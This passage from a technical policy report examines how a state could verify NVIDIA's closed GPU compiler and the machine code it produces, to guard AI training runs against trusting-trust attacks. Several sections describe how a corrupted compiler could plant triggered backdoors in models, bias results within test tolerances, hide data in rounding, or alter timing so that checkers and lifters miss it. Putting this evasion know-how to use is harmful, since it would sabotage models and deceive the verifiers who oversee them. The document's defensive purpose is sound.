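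A replacement for `ptxas` therefore needs a table of how long each instruction takes. NVIDIA does not publish these times, but outsiders have measured them. Overestimating a time makes the program slow, while underestimating it makes the program wrong. A saboteur who altered one number in the table could cause rare errors that looked like a hardware fault, so the table needs the same review as the code.

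### Assemblers from decoded instruction sets

SASS is still largely undocumented (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026), but NVIDIA supplies a disassembler that turns SASS machine code into text. Hayes and colleagues used it to work out the encoding automatically. They compiled ordinary programs with NVIDIA's compiler and disassembled the results, which gave them many instructions in both text and binary form. If an instruction's first operand is register 9, for example, its bits must contain 1001 somewhere. That pattern may occur in several places, but a second example with a different register rules most of them out.

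Real programs do not use every form of every instruction, so Hayes and colleagues flipped single bits in known instructions, disassembled the altered versions and checked how the text had changed. Their software then generated assemblers in C++ from the results. These assemblers reproduced every program the researchers tried, on four GPU generations from Fermi to Pascal. None of those chips has tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic on current GPUs.

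OpenPPL's *CuAssembler* (2022) is a copy of another open assembler, written in Python. It is described as being for "all generations of SASS, hopefully", but nobody appears to have updated this copy since March 2023, before NVIDIA announced Blackwell. Like the assemblers from Hayes and colleagues, it takes SASS text as input, which for a Triton kernel would still have to come from `ptxas`. A state could use such a tool to write a few critical kernels by hand, but it does not replace `ptxas` for the rest.

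Both projects learned the encoding from NVIDIA's closed software. If the disassembler described some instructions falsely, an assembler built from those descriptions would produce code that computed the wrong thing, but tests on a real chip could still reveal the error. Checking the assembler's output against the disassembler alone would miss it, because the disassembler would repeat the same false descriptions.

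### An open compiler that matched `ptxas`

GASS is closer to what a state needs. *An LLVM-based Open-Source Compiler for NVIDIA GPUs* (Yan, Wang and Chu, 2022) describes it as an addition to LLVM that turns LLVM IR directly into SASS. Triton already produces LLVM IR, so GASS removes both PTX and `ptxas` from the path. Yan and colleagues wrote it in about 14,000 lines of code and measured the instruction times themselves.

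They tested GASS on a V100, a Volta-generation chip, using Triton's matrix multiplication kernels. The kernels ran on the tensor cores with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. On average, GASS's code was 3% faster than that of `ptxas` 11.4. One optimisation, which replaces short branches with instructions that execute only when a condition is true, raised throughput by 23%.

For a state, the main attraction is that GASS has source, so a verifier could extend the PTX test to compare finished cubins.

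The result is good, but it covers one operation on an old chip. GASS supports Volta, Turing and Ampere, and is based on LLVM 12, which is much older than the version that current Triton releases require. Later data-centre chips have different tensor-core instructions. *Binary Layout* counts 2,544 encoding functions in `ptxas` for data-centre Blackwell alone. A state would not need all of these, because a replacement only has to handle the instructions in the limited set of kernels that a training run uses. Extending GASS to handle those instructions on newer chips looks feasible for a small expert team, but nobody has published such a version for the H100 or anything newer.

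### Mesa's compiler and its use for machine learning

The most active independent compiler is NAK, which comes from computer graphics. It is part of NVK, an open driver for NVIDIA GPUs in Mesa, a collection of open graphics software. Programs use NVK through Vulkan. Ekstrand (2025) reports working support for GPU generations from Kepler to Blackwell in *Nouveau/NVK Update*.

NVK gained support for tensor cores in 2025. Herbst (2025), in *Cooperative Matrix in NVK*, lists 8-bit integers and 16- and 32-bit floating-point numbers, in all the sizes the hardware supports. In a small matrix benchmark, NVK at first reached 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's software. The main version later reached 70% and a development version 92%. Most of the gap came from a few ordinary mistakes. Correcting how the driver divides up the chip's shared memory doubled the speed, and making certain instructions wait only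 for nearby threads, not the whole GPU, added 50%.

Full language models are a harder test. airlied (2025), in *ramalama/mesa*, ran one with 8 billion parameters through llama.cpp on two NVIDIA cards in July 2025 and found NVK "a fair way behind" NVIDIA's Vulkan driver. Some of the improvements that Herbst describes came later, so the gap has probably narrowed. NVIDIA's Vulkan driver was slower than CUDA in these tests. The tests covered only running a trained model, on gaming and workstation cards. There seem to be no published results for training with NVK or for running it on an H100 or B200.

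| Tool | What it translates | GPU generations | Tensor cores | Speed compared with NVIDIA's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers from Hayes and colleagues | SASS text | Fermi to Pascal | These chips have none | Does not apply: it encodes code that somebody else has optimised |
| CuAssembler | SASS text | "All generations", but no updates since March 2023 | No test reported | Does not apply, for the same reason |
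| GASS | LLVM IR | Volta to Ampere | Yes, tested on the V100 | 3% faster on one operation |
| NAK | Vulkan programs | Kepler to Blackwell | Yes | Up to 92% in a small benchmark, further behind on a language model |

If code built with a replacement runs at a fraction *r* of the original speed throughout, a training run takes 1/*r* times as long. That is about 9% longer at 92% of the original speed and about 43% longer at 70%. On a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, either delay would cost far more than a compiler team, so a state that chose this route should spend money on making the compiled code faster.

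A state could not simply replace `ptxas` with NAK, because NAK does not accept PTX and its output goes to NVK, whereas PyTorch, Triton and XLA expect CUDA. Someone would have to write a translator from LLVM IR to NAK's internal form, then either package the result as a cubin for NVIDIA's driver or adapt the frameworks to Vulkan. NAK is also written in Rust, so a state that builds everything from a readable seed would have to bootstrap Rust.

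Although NAK is independent of NVIDIA's code, it still relies on information from NVIDIA. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* shows that the developers rely partly on reverse-engineered encodings, which they test against NVIDIA's disassembler. They also run instructions on real chips to see what they do, which is a more valuable check. For recent chips, NVIDIA has given Red Hat the instruction times under a confidentiality agreement. Before that, the developers had to use cautious estimates based on their own measurements. This is a small precedent for limited cooperation, and a state might find it easier to get a table of instruction times from NVIDIA than the source of `ptxas`.

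Support for new chips arrives late because, as Ekstrand notes, the encoding changes from one generation to the next. Mesa warns that it may take up to a year after a launch. For Blackwell, one developer got a card in March 2025, another in May, and a third worked only from the disassembler's output. Three people, none of them full-time, do nearly all the work on the driver's Linux kernel component, and Ekstrand describes them as "barely keeping the lights on". A state that depended on this software would have to pay for its upkeep.

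### How closed code can return

Replacing `ptxas` achieves little if the driver recompiles the kernel. The environment variable `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT` makes NVIDIA's driver ignore a program's compiled cubins and compile its PTX instead, so anyone who could set it on a training machine could undo the replacement. `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` prevents this compilation, but removing all PTX from the files on the training machines is safer because the driver then has nothing to compile.

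A cubin may also contain a second version of the kernel. *PTXAS v13.0* describes a section called `.nv.capmerc`, which holds another encoding of the code for debugging and patching. A verifier who checked only the main code section would miss it. A replacement compiler can leave this section out, but a state that keeps `ptxas` should find out whether the driver ever uses the second version before trusting any check on the first.

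According to *Peephole Optimization*, NVIDIA's linker can also change machine code, making small improvements to instructions already in their final encoding. A state that replaces `ptxas` should therefore avoid this linker too, for instance by compiling each kernel as one complete piece.

The driver loads every cubin, so it could in principle alter one before it reaches the chip. For Turing and later chips, NVIDIA publishes the source of the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. The larger part that CUDA programs call, which includes the PTX compiler, is still closed. Using NVK would remove that part but would mean giving up CUDA.

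None of these measures affects the ready-made kernels in cuBLAS and cuDNN. A state can configure its frameworks to generate matrix multiplications through Triton and to stop the run if anything calls a closed library. It can also build kernels from CUTLASS. On the CUTLASS project page, NVIDIA claims peak speeds comparable to those of cuBLAS, based on its own measurements. CUTLASS is C++ source that normally goes through NVIDIA's compiler and `ptxas`, so using it removes the closed library but not the closed assembler. More recent release notes recommend CUDA Toolkit 13.3 for the best machine code, which would be awkward for a state that had reviewed 13.0 and wanted to stay with it. NCCL is less of a problem because NVIDIA publishes its source and a state can compile it.

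Even an open driver can load closed kernels. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's open-source NVK Vulkan driver gets experimental DLSS support in Mesa 26.2* reports that NVK can now load NVIDIA's ready-made CUDA binaries for DLSS, which sharpens images in games. Users have to switch this on, and a training cluster doesn't need it, so a state that adopts NVK should build it without DLSS support.

Triton may soon rely less on PTX. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a new route through CUDA Tile IR, another intermediate form. The compiler for CUDA Tile IR, `tileiras`, is also closed, and maknee expects it to hold surprises like the "cutlass" rule. A state should keep Triton on its existing PTX route, or the PTX test will no longer cover the code that the chip runs.

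### Hardware with an open compiler

Using AMD's GPUs avoids the closed PTX assembler. LLVM's back end for AMD hardware, mentioned in *In defense of NIR* (Ekstrand, 2022), turns LLVM IR into the machine code that the chip executes. Triton and XLA support AMD hardware through this back end. AMD also publishes manuals for its instruction sets, including those of the Instinct chips it sells for training.

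A state can therefore apply DDC to the whole compiler, including the last step. The less demanding test also becomes stronger, because a verifier can compare the final machine code rather than just PTX. If the files match and reviewers have read the source, no unexamined compiler remains between the Triton code and the chip. A person can also look up a doubtful instruction in AMD's manual.

AMD's GPU computing platform, ROCm, is mostly open source, including its main library for matrix multiplication. A state should compile ROCm's libraries itself and look for any kernels that come ready-made. The firmware, which AMD's open Linux driver loads onto the GPU at start-up, is still closed. It does not compile kernels, but it helps control how they run, so the state has to trust AMD for the firmware as well as the chip.

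Such software can be hard to take over even when it is open source. airlied complains that CUDA, ROCm and Intel's equivalent are all far too complex, and that nobody outside the vendors could support or fix some of the open parts. The same tests also compared ROCm with radv, Mesa's Vulkan driver for AMD, on an AMD card. radv generated text faster but processed the prompt more slowly. It normally uses its own compiler back end instead of LLVM, so some AMD cards have two open compilers of largely separate origin, while nothing comparable exists for training on NVIDIA's hardware.

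The position for other suppliers is less clear, partly because it has been changing:

| Supplier | Open | Closed | How far a state could apply DDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Triton, XLA, LLVM's PTX back end, CUTLASS | `ptxas`, the linker, the driver's compiler, cuBLAS, cuDNN | As far as PTX |
| AMD | The compiler, most libraries, the Linux driver | Firmware | As far as machine code |
| Huawei | Triton-Ascend and much of CANN | Apparently the compiler that produces machine code | As far as the input to that compiler |
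| AWS | The driver and some tools for writing kernels | The main compiler, at least until recently | As far as the input to that compiler |

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA for its Ascend chips. In September 2025, Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source by the end of that year, but it promised only open interfaces for the compiler and its virtual instruction set. An open interface lets other people's tools send programs to the compiler, as PTX does for `ptxas`, but gives a verifier no source to compile. A state considering Ascend chips should ask for the source of the program that writes the machine code, even if Huawei calls the whole platform open.

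AWS designs its own training chips, Trainium, and supplies a set of tools for them called Neuron. It has traditionally distributed the main Neuron compiler as a binary. In late 2025, AWS announced that it would open-source the compiler for NKI, its language for writing kernels. This would help with handwritten kernels, but most of a model usually goes through the main compiler. Customers also rent Trainium chips in Amazon's data centres, so even with all the source, a state would depend on Amazon to run the binary the state had checked.

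## Checking the machine code and the numbers it produces

A state that keeps its NVIDIA chips will probably have to keep `ptxas` too, without being able to verify it. It can still check what `ptxas` produces. A training run uses a limited set of GPU kernels, so the state only needs to know that `ptxas` compiled those correctly, not that it would compile every program correctly. The state can read the kernels' machine code, try to prove that the code matches the PTX, or run the kernels and compare the results with those from another compiler or chip.

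### Freezing and reading the kernels

The PTX test already requires a list of the run's kernels. If the state also stores each kernel's cubin beside its PTX, and the training machines load only those cubins, `ptxas` isn't used during the run. Any payload `ptxas` added must then be in the stored files, which inspectors can examine without time pressure.

NVIDIA's two disassemblers, `cuobjdump` and `nvdisasm`, turn the cubins into text that takes skill to read. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU's SASS code* shows that the usual listing omits attributes with default values, so the instruction printed as `LDG.E.SYS` is `LDG.E.EN.32.WEAK.SYS.noprivate` in full. Instructions also use registers that the text does not name. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tensor-core instruction on H100-generation chips that names four registers but accesses 164.

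Inspectors can narrow the search by looking for decisions that depend on data. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that in fast machine-learning kernels, the values in the tensors rarely determine which branch a thread takes or which address it reads. A trigger has to examine those values, so a program could trace every comparison in a kernel back to its inputs and flag any that depends on tensor data. In a matrix multiplication, a detector like ImpNet's should stand out. Some kernels, such as those that pick the largest scores, compare data for good reasons, and a person would have to read those. This screen is an inference from how such kernels work, and a state would need to test it before relying on it.

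### Why NVIDIA's disassembler is weak evidence

`nvdisasm` comes from the same supplier as `ptxas`, so an attacker who can corrupt one might also be able to corrupt the other. The corrupted disassembler could then leave out the instructions that `ptxas` added, or print harmless ones in their place.

PNF Software sells an independent disassembler for chips from Volta to Blackwell as part of its product JEB. Its developer tested it on more than 100 million distinct instructions from about 620,000 kernels, aiming for full agreement with NVIDIA's two tools. The test therefore treated NVIDIA's output as correct, and if NVIDIA's tools had misdescribed an instruction, JEB would probably have copied the mistake. The developer also credits DocumentSASS, an unofficial description of the instruction sets. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) also takes its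 encodings from DocumentSASS, covering 975 instruction forms for data-centre Blackwell chips, and checks them field by field against `nvdisasm`. These tools are thus less independent of NVIDIA, and of each other, than they appear.

An old copy of an independent disassembler is still useful because it cannot contain a false decoding that NVIDIA's tools adopted later. If a copy from 2025 and a new `nvdisasm` decode the same bytes differently, the state has reason to investigate.

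Another partial check is to turn the text printed by `nvdisasm` back into machine code and compare it with the original. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) did this with an assembler learned from pairs of instructions and their disassembly, and every section of code compared matched exactly. A match suggests that the text omits nothing, because an assembler working from the text alone could not restore two different instructions that were printed identically. The text could still misdescribe what an instruction does.

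Running instructions on the chip itself provides better evidence. In *NVLift*, Wan, Tan and Tian used NVIDIA's debugger to pause programs just before an instruction, put chosen values into its registers and run that one instruction. They then checked the result against their prediction. A state could do this without the debugger by writing small test programs that store each result in memory.

### Translating machine code back into LLVM IR

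Nobody can read thousands of long kernels carefully, so researchers have written lifters, which translate SASS back into LLVM IR. Many existing analysis tools can then process that IR.

NVLift, the lifter from Wan and colleagues, supports 47 of the 163 instructions in the Turing generation. Those 47 account for 88.39% of the 90 million instructions in 18 NVIDIA libraries. This is less useful than it sounds, because a single unsupported instruction leaves a gap in a kernel. If unsupported instructions were spread evenly, the chance that a kernel of 100 instructions contained none would be

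0.8839¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000004

In practice they cluster, so the real figure is higher. But the 47 include no tensor-core instructions, so they leave out the matrix multiplications that matter most.

Wan and colleagues lifted 11 kernels, including common neural-network operations. They recompiled the lifted code and compared its results with those of a reference version. Five kernels passed. The other six stopped with memory errors, probably because the lifter had misread their address calculations.

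CuLifter, the newer tool from Zhao and colleagues, is much closer to what a state needs. It lifted all 11,977 kernels in its test collection to valid LLVM IR, including 4,137 from cuBLAS and 6,347 from cuDNN. To check that the lifted code was correct, they compiled it for a CPU and compared its results with the GPU's. They could test only 3,584 kernels this way, because the rest had no identifiable output or crashed on the invented inputs. Of those tested, 96.3% passed. Lifting the whole collection took less than five hours on one processor core, so computing time would not be an obstacle.

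The tool still has gaps in the areas that matter for training. Zhao and colleagues describe their CPU substitute for tensor-core instructions only as "correct for lane 0", the first of the 32 threads that run together, so its accuracy for the other threads is unclear. Their CPU tests also do not yet support the H100 features that let groups of thread blocks work together.

Neither lifter would reveal sabotaged timing. NVLift discards the 24 bits of scheduling information in each Turing instruction, which include how long the chip should wait. CuLifter's tests run on a CPU, where the GPU's waiting times have no effect. An attacker could therefore shorten a wait and the lifted program would still look correct. The state would have to check the waits separately, against the same kind of timing table that a replacement for `ptxas` needs.

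### Proving that the PTX and the machine code agree

Translation validation proves, for one particular compilation, that the output does what the input says. The compiler itself can remain unverified, because the state uses only outputs that pass. For a kernel with PTX *P* and machine code *S*, the aim is to prove that

*P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every input *x*

A brief search found no published tool that does this for PTX and SASS, but most of the parts exist. LLVM can turn lifted code back into PTX, as Wan and colleagues did in their tests, and several recent tools compare two PTX programs. A state could combine them:

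PTX → `ptxas` → SASS → lifter → LLVM IR → LLVM → second PTX

A checker would then compare the second PTX with the original. NVLift starts from the text that `nvdisasm` prints, so the state should use an independent disassembler instead. The state could also lift a kernel from cuBLAS, whose kernels come without source, and compare it with a simple matrix multiplication that the state's engineers had written.

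The checkers use symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables instead of numbers. Suppose one kernel computes (*x* + *y*)² and another computes *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². The checker subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. The result is zero, so the kernels agree on every input, including any an attacker might have chosen as a trigger.

Driscoll and colleagues describe their tool, Volta (unrelated to NVIDIA's chip generation of the same name), as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They used it to prove that optimised kernels written by people, language models and a compiler matched simple reference versions. Volta compares only one thread block of a kernel with its counterpart in the other, so it cannot handle kernels that divide the work between blocks differently.

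Vu and Tan (2026) removed that limit in *Racer* and tested their checker on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. For 1,698 of them, it proved equivalence to a reference in at least one configuration and found no possible bug in any other. They also used it to find 82 real bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Each proof holds only for particular tensor sizes and launch settings, which is a drawback for a general library but matters little for a frozen training run, because the state already knows its sizes and settings.

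Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, used a more laborious method. They described PTX in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved several kernels correct with help from language models. Their 67-instruction version of FlashAttention needed 2,045 lines of proof, and a 98-instruction matrix multiplication using H100 tensor cores needed 16,973. They wrote these kernels by hand because optimised compiler output is harder to reason about.

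| Tool | Kernels it handled | Time or effort | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (the checker) | Reductions, matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention | Under 3 minutes each | Branches or addresses that depend on data |
| RACER | 1,698 of 2,408 proved | 6 seconds on average for a sample of 40 | 499 kernels, for reasons that include data-dependent branches and unsupported instructions |
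| Lean model of PTX | 9 handwritten kernels with 454 instructions | 34,034 lines of proof | Rounding, and so far no compiler output |

Other tools work further from the machine code. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), for example, presents Dirigo, which checks CUDA code directly against a PyTorch reference. Dirigo could help a state review handwritten kernels but would not detect anything that `ptxas` added.

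All three tools in the table treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. This is reasonable, because optimised kernels usually add numbers in a different order from the reference and so round differently, but it means the tools cannot detect sabotage through rounding. The Volta checker treats a conversion between number formats as no change. If `ptxas` rounded every intermediate result to 16 bits and then converted it back to 32, the proof would still succeed, even though the kernel had lost much of its precision. The tools would also miss the rounding differences that activate the backdoor of Chen and colleagues. Koska and colleagues leave the question of whether rounding could make training fail to future work, and they explicitly assume that `ptxas` and the hardware are correct.

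A check on `ptxas` could be stricter. The compilers have settled the order of a kernel's additions by the time it reaches PTX. There is little reason for `ptxas` to change that order, though it may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. A checker could therefore treat each floating-point operation as a black box and require the machine code to apply the same operations to the same values in the same order, so that an added rounding step would cause a mismatch.

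Such a checker would also reject some legitimate kernels. NVIDIA's compilers often manipulate the bits of a floating-point number as if they were an integer, for speed, and Zhao and colleagues found more than 1.5 million places where compiled code switches type like this without a conversion. Engineers would have to add a rule to the checker for each of these tricks. Vu and Tan did something similar with templates that match, for instance, the long sequence of instructions that calculates a logarithm.

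### Why correct kernels give different numbers

Running kernels is easier than proving anything about them. The state runs the kernel under test and a second version on the same inputs, then compares their outputs. The second version comes from an independent compiler or runs on another manufacturer's chip. This comparison might well have exposed the XLA:TPU fault that degraded Anthropic's models, since the same code gave correct results on a CPU.

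The difficulty is that correct kernels can disagree. The 16-bit format BF16 has eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The position of the brackets therefore changes the answer:

(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

The answers differ by 0.8%, although neither calculation contains a mistake. A tester who demanded identical results would reject many honest kernels, so testers accept a second result *y*′ if it is close enough to the first result *y*:

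|*y* − *y*′| ≤ *t* × |*y*|

For kernels outside cuBLAS and cuDNN, Zhao and colleagues set the tolerance *t* at 10⁻⁵ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones.

### What fits inside a tolerance

Vu and Tan found six bugs whose errors were small enough to fall within the tolerance. One was in a kernel in FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels. The kernel has to recover a variance *v* from a stored number *r* = 1/√(*v* + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correct formula is 1/*r*² − ε, but the kernel adds ε, which gives *v* + 2ε. With *v* = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the result is 1.00002. The formula is wrong for every input, but the error can be small enough to pass a test.

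An attacker could write a kernel that raises every result by half the tolerance. It would pass every comparison, and errors that all point the same way accumulate much faster in training than random ones. The attacker could also use a difference within the tolerance as a trigger. Chen and colleagues needed only a difference in the last digits of a number to switch on a backdoor later in the network.

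The tolerance also leaves room to hide data. Around any 32-bit floating-point number, at least 160 other values lie within a relative distance of 10⁻⁵. By choosing among them, a corrupt kernel could store about 7 bits in each result. A million results would hold

7 × 1,000,000 bits ≈ 875 kilobytes

This would help an attacker only if the results left the building at full precision. A state that publishes or transmits the results should round them first.

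Testers can detect a steady bias if they record the sign of each difference as well as whether it passes. If ordinary rounding errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size σ, the average of *N* errors has a typical size of σ/√*N*. A bias of σ/100 is five times that size when *N* = 250,000, which is fewer than the entries in a 512 by 512 matrix. Ordinary rounding can also be biased, as the failures in GPT-2 training showed, so a steady bias is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack. This check would not detect errors whose signs an attacker had balanced.

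Comparing only the declared output can miss damage elsewhere in memory. Vu and Tan found a kernel that calculated 64 results correctly and then wrote 4,032 more values past the end of its output. Testers should fill the surrounding memory with a known pattern before each run and check afterwards that the pattern has not changed.

### When exact comparison is possible

The cheapest exact test uses whole numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. If the entries of both matrices are small integers and every partial sum stays within that limit, no rounding occurs and the order of the additions stops mattering. For entries between −8 and 8 and sums of 4,096 products, the largest possible total is

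4,096 × 8 × 8 = 262,144

If the test inputs are integers small enough that every product and sum is exact, every correct kernel must produce the same bits on every chip, and the kernels run no slower. Some tensor-core modes keep fewer digits while adding, so tests of those modes need smaller integers. These tests catch wrong indices, missing terms and constant biases. Testers also need to use ordinary data, because integer inputs do not test how a kernel rounds, and a payload could detect them and stay inactive.

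With ordinary data, two versions match exactly only if they perform the same operations in the same order and round in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report comparing the cuBLAS and cuDNN kernels bit for bit. To reproduce some of the GPU's results on a CPU, they had to imitate NVIDIA's reciprocal instruction, which gives an answer about three of the smallest possible steps above the standard one. Tensor cores are harder to imitate because PTX does not specify all of their internal arithmetic. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models three generations of tensor cores in a form that automated provers can use, which may help a state predict their exact results.

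A state can also compare results exactly when it repeats part of a training run with the same cubins on the same kind of chip. Threads must add numbers in a fixed order, and batch sizes must stay the same because many kernels divide a sum differently when the batch size changes. Engineers can instead write kernels that keep the same order for every batch size, but these run somewhat slower because they don't adapt to each size. A match would show that the recorded data and kernels produced the recorded weights. It would not rule out a payload inserted by `ptxas`, because any payload in the cubins would act in both runs.

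The fixed order has to apply throughout the original run, since nobody can later reproduce a step exactly if its order was left to chance. If this slows training by a fraction *s*, and the state later repeats a fraction *f* of the steps, the total computing time is

(1 + *s*) × (1 + *f*)

times that of an ordinary run. With *s* = 10% and *f* = 1%, the extra cost is 11.1%, nearly all of it from the slowdown. The 10% is only an illustration, and a state should measure the slowdown on its own model before committing to a fixed order.

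### How many tests it takes to hit a trigger

However precise the comparison, a test exposes a backdoor only if one of its inputs sets off the trigger. ImpNet's text trigger had an entropy of about 22 bits. If testers draw inputs uniformly from 2²² equally likely patterns, one of which is the trigger, they will need on average

2²² = 4,194,304

tries to hit it. After that many tries, they still have a 37% chance of having missed it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 19 million tries. At 1,000 tests a second, this is between five and six hours of work, which any state could afford.

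The calculation assumes that the testers know what kind of pattern to sample. If they used ordinary text instead, even 19 million sentences would probably miss the trigger.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding the 300-bit image trigger. A machine that had run a billion billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10⁵⁴ of the possible patterns. A trigger inside a single kernel can be just as rare, since a condition on the exact values of ten 32-bit numbers specifies 320 bits.

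A symbolic checker can find bugs that random tests would hit only by luck, because it solves for inputs on which the two expressions differ, however few there are. Seven of Vu and Tan's bugs appeared only at special values that random tests seldom produce. In one, a function that should return zero for an input of exactly 0.5 returned 0.5. A 300-bit trigger in lifted machine code would appear as an extra term in an expression, or as a data-dependent branch, which the checker would not follow. Inspectors would know from either result which kernel to read. The checker would also fail to analyze some harmless kernels, as RACER did with about a fifth of its collection, and inspectors would have to read those as well.

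## How far a state should go, and in what order

Compiler checks take skilled engineers, whom a state could instead use to protect its passwords, networks and build servers. Nobody has publicly caught an attacker using a full trusting-trust attack, and the best-known build-system compromises were all simpler. A state therefore needs a reason to work on compilers at all, and then an order for the work.

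### The case for ordinary security first

The best-documented compromise is that of SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helps large firms and federal agencies manage their networks. The intruders entered its development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing code there, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They left the compiler alone. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how their implant checked the build server every second for Microsoft's build program. When it found Orion being built, it checked that one source file was the version it expected and replaced it with a copy containing a backdoor. After the build, it restored the original, so anyone who read the source before or after the build would have found it clean. The added code also suppressed compiler warnings about itself, so the build log looked normal.

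Two other attackers did not need a self-copying compiler. The maintainer behind the xz backdoor put part of it in the release archives but not in the public source repository. In the XcodeGhost case of 2015, iPhone developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's development tools, from file-sharing sites, partly because downloads from Apple were slow. The apps they built, including a version of WeChat, contained code that sent information about the phone to the attacker. Developers could remove the code by installing Xcode from Apple and rebuilding their apps.

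Induc, the Delphi virus, is the nearest case to Thompson's attack outside a laboratory. Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, published by the security firm Kaspersky, explains how it spread. When an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi, it copied the source of a standard library file, added its own code, compiled the result over the clean library and deleted the altered source. Every program later built on that machine carried the virus to other machines:

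infected program → Delphi library → new program → next Delphi library

Induc left the compiler itself clean, so recompiling the library from its original source would have removed the infection until somebody ran another infected program. The virus reached a popular media player, a messaging program and malware for stealing bank details, whose writers had evidently compiled it on infected machines. A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified the virus on 12 August 2009. Kaspersky says it had escaped detection for more than a year, although the earliest infected files Kaspersky mentions date from November or December 2008. The company doubted that criminals would adopt the method, because they had plenty of simpler ones.

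An attacker also has simpler ways to attack a training run. Someone with a stolen administrator's password could copy the weights, alter the training data or replace a finished cubin without knowing anything about compilers. A state that verified every compiler but left that account unprotected would be no safer from this attacker.

### Why a state may still face a compiler attack

States are the attackers most likely to have the patience for a trusting-trust attack. The SolarWinds intruders had been inside the company's network for more than five months when they built the implant that CrowdStrike analysed, and the public learned of the attack only in December 2020. CrowdStrike did not attribute the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Malware Implant Discovered as Part of SolarWinds Attack* calls the attackers Russian, and in 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

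A patient attacker gains something from a self-copying compiler that a password cannot provide. Suppose that a state changes its passwords and rebuilds its systems from reviewed source once a year, and that each clean-up removes an ordinary implant with probability *d*. The chance that the implant is still there after *n* years is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each clean-up independently has an 80% chance of removing an ordinary backdoor. The chance that the backdoor survives three clean-ups is then 0.8%. A self-copying compiler attack survives all three, and every source audit in between, if the state rebuilds with its old compiler each time. This advantage disappears if the attacker can easily break in again, so the attack is worthwhile mainly against a state with good ordinary defences, and becomes more attractive as those defences improve.

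Kaspersky's reason for expecting little from Induc's successors is also weaker for neural networks. Induc stayed hidden because it only copied itself, so antivirus programs had no data theft or network connections to detect. Kaspersky expected that any useful payload would have exposed it, but a payload that makes a matrix multiplication slightly wrong needs no network connection either.

The cost of the defence matters as much as the likelihood of the attack. Wheeler points out that a defender using diverse double-compiling (DDC) can choose the second compiler after the attacker has acted. Checking a host compiler is cheap compared with a large training run, but getting and reading the source of `ptxas` is not. A state should fix its ordinary security first, check the host compiler soon afterwards, and spend heavily on the closed tools only if the model is important enough.

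### What happened when the UK tried to match Huawei's binaries

The best public record of a government trying to verify a foreign supplier's builds comes from the UK. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, while GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, controlled their security clearances.

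Members of Parliament objected to this arrangement, but a review by the National Security Adviser (2013) defended it. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. The review recommended stronger oversight instead, with GCHQ leading the selection of senior staff and chairing a new board. NVIDIA may well have similar agreements covering parts of its toolchain, so a state should ask about them before it negotiates access.

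Matching binaries to source went badly at first. In 2018 the Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) reported that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. Huawei had delivered everything again by the end of 2017, and the new packages all contained more code. The centre and Huawei then tried to make four products build repeatably, and after "significant effort from all sides" they had succeeded with one. The board expected the remaining products to follow by mid-2020.

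A year later, no UK operator had managed to install that one version, because it depended on other versions that their networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) listed why the other builds were so difficult. Build machines still contained source code from earlier jobs. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Some compilers gave different output from the same input, or changed their optimisations according to environment variables, as `ptxas` can. The board doubted that continuing was worthwhile until Huawei had rebuilt the whole process. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led the technical work, had first demanded proper control of these builds in 2010. It did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

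The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) could finally report matches for eight product builds, nine years after the centre opened. It called the matching "a bespoke project", meaning that Huawei's normal build process still did not produce matching builds, and the NCSC did not expect the matching to last. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also reports eight matches for 2020, but it is unclear whether these were the same builds. By then Huawei had promised matching builds for every official release of its carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020.

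The standard was also looser than DDC's. The centre wanted a binary equivalent to Huawei's, "not necessarily identical", with any differences explained. It was trying to recreate Huawei's own build environment, so a corrupt compiler there could have affected both binaries. The programme was a useful test of whether Huawei had supplied the right source, but it was not designed to catch a trusting-trust attack.

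A post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, called it unfair to ask this only of Huawei, since other makers of operating systems and firmware rarely achieved it. That was a fair point at the time, and it suggests that even an honest NVIDIA might struggle to meet the same request.

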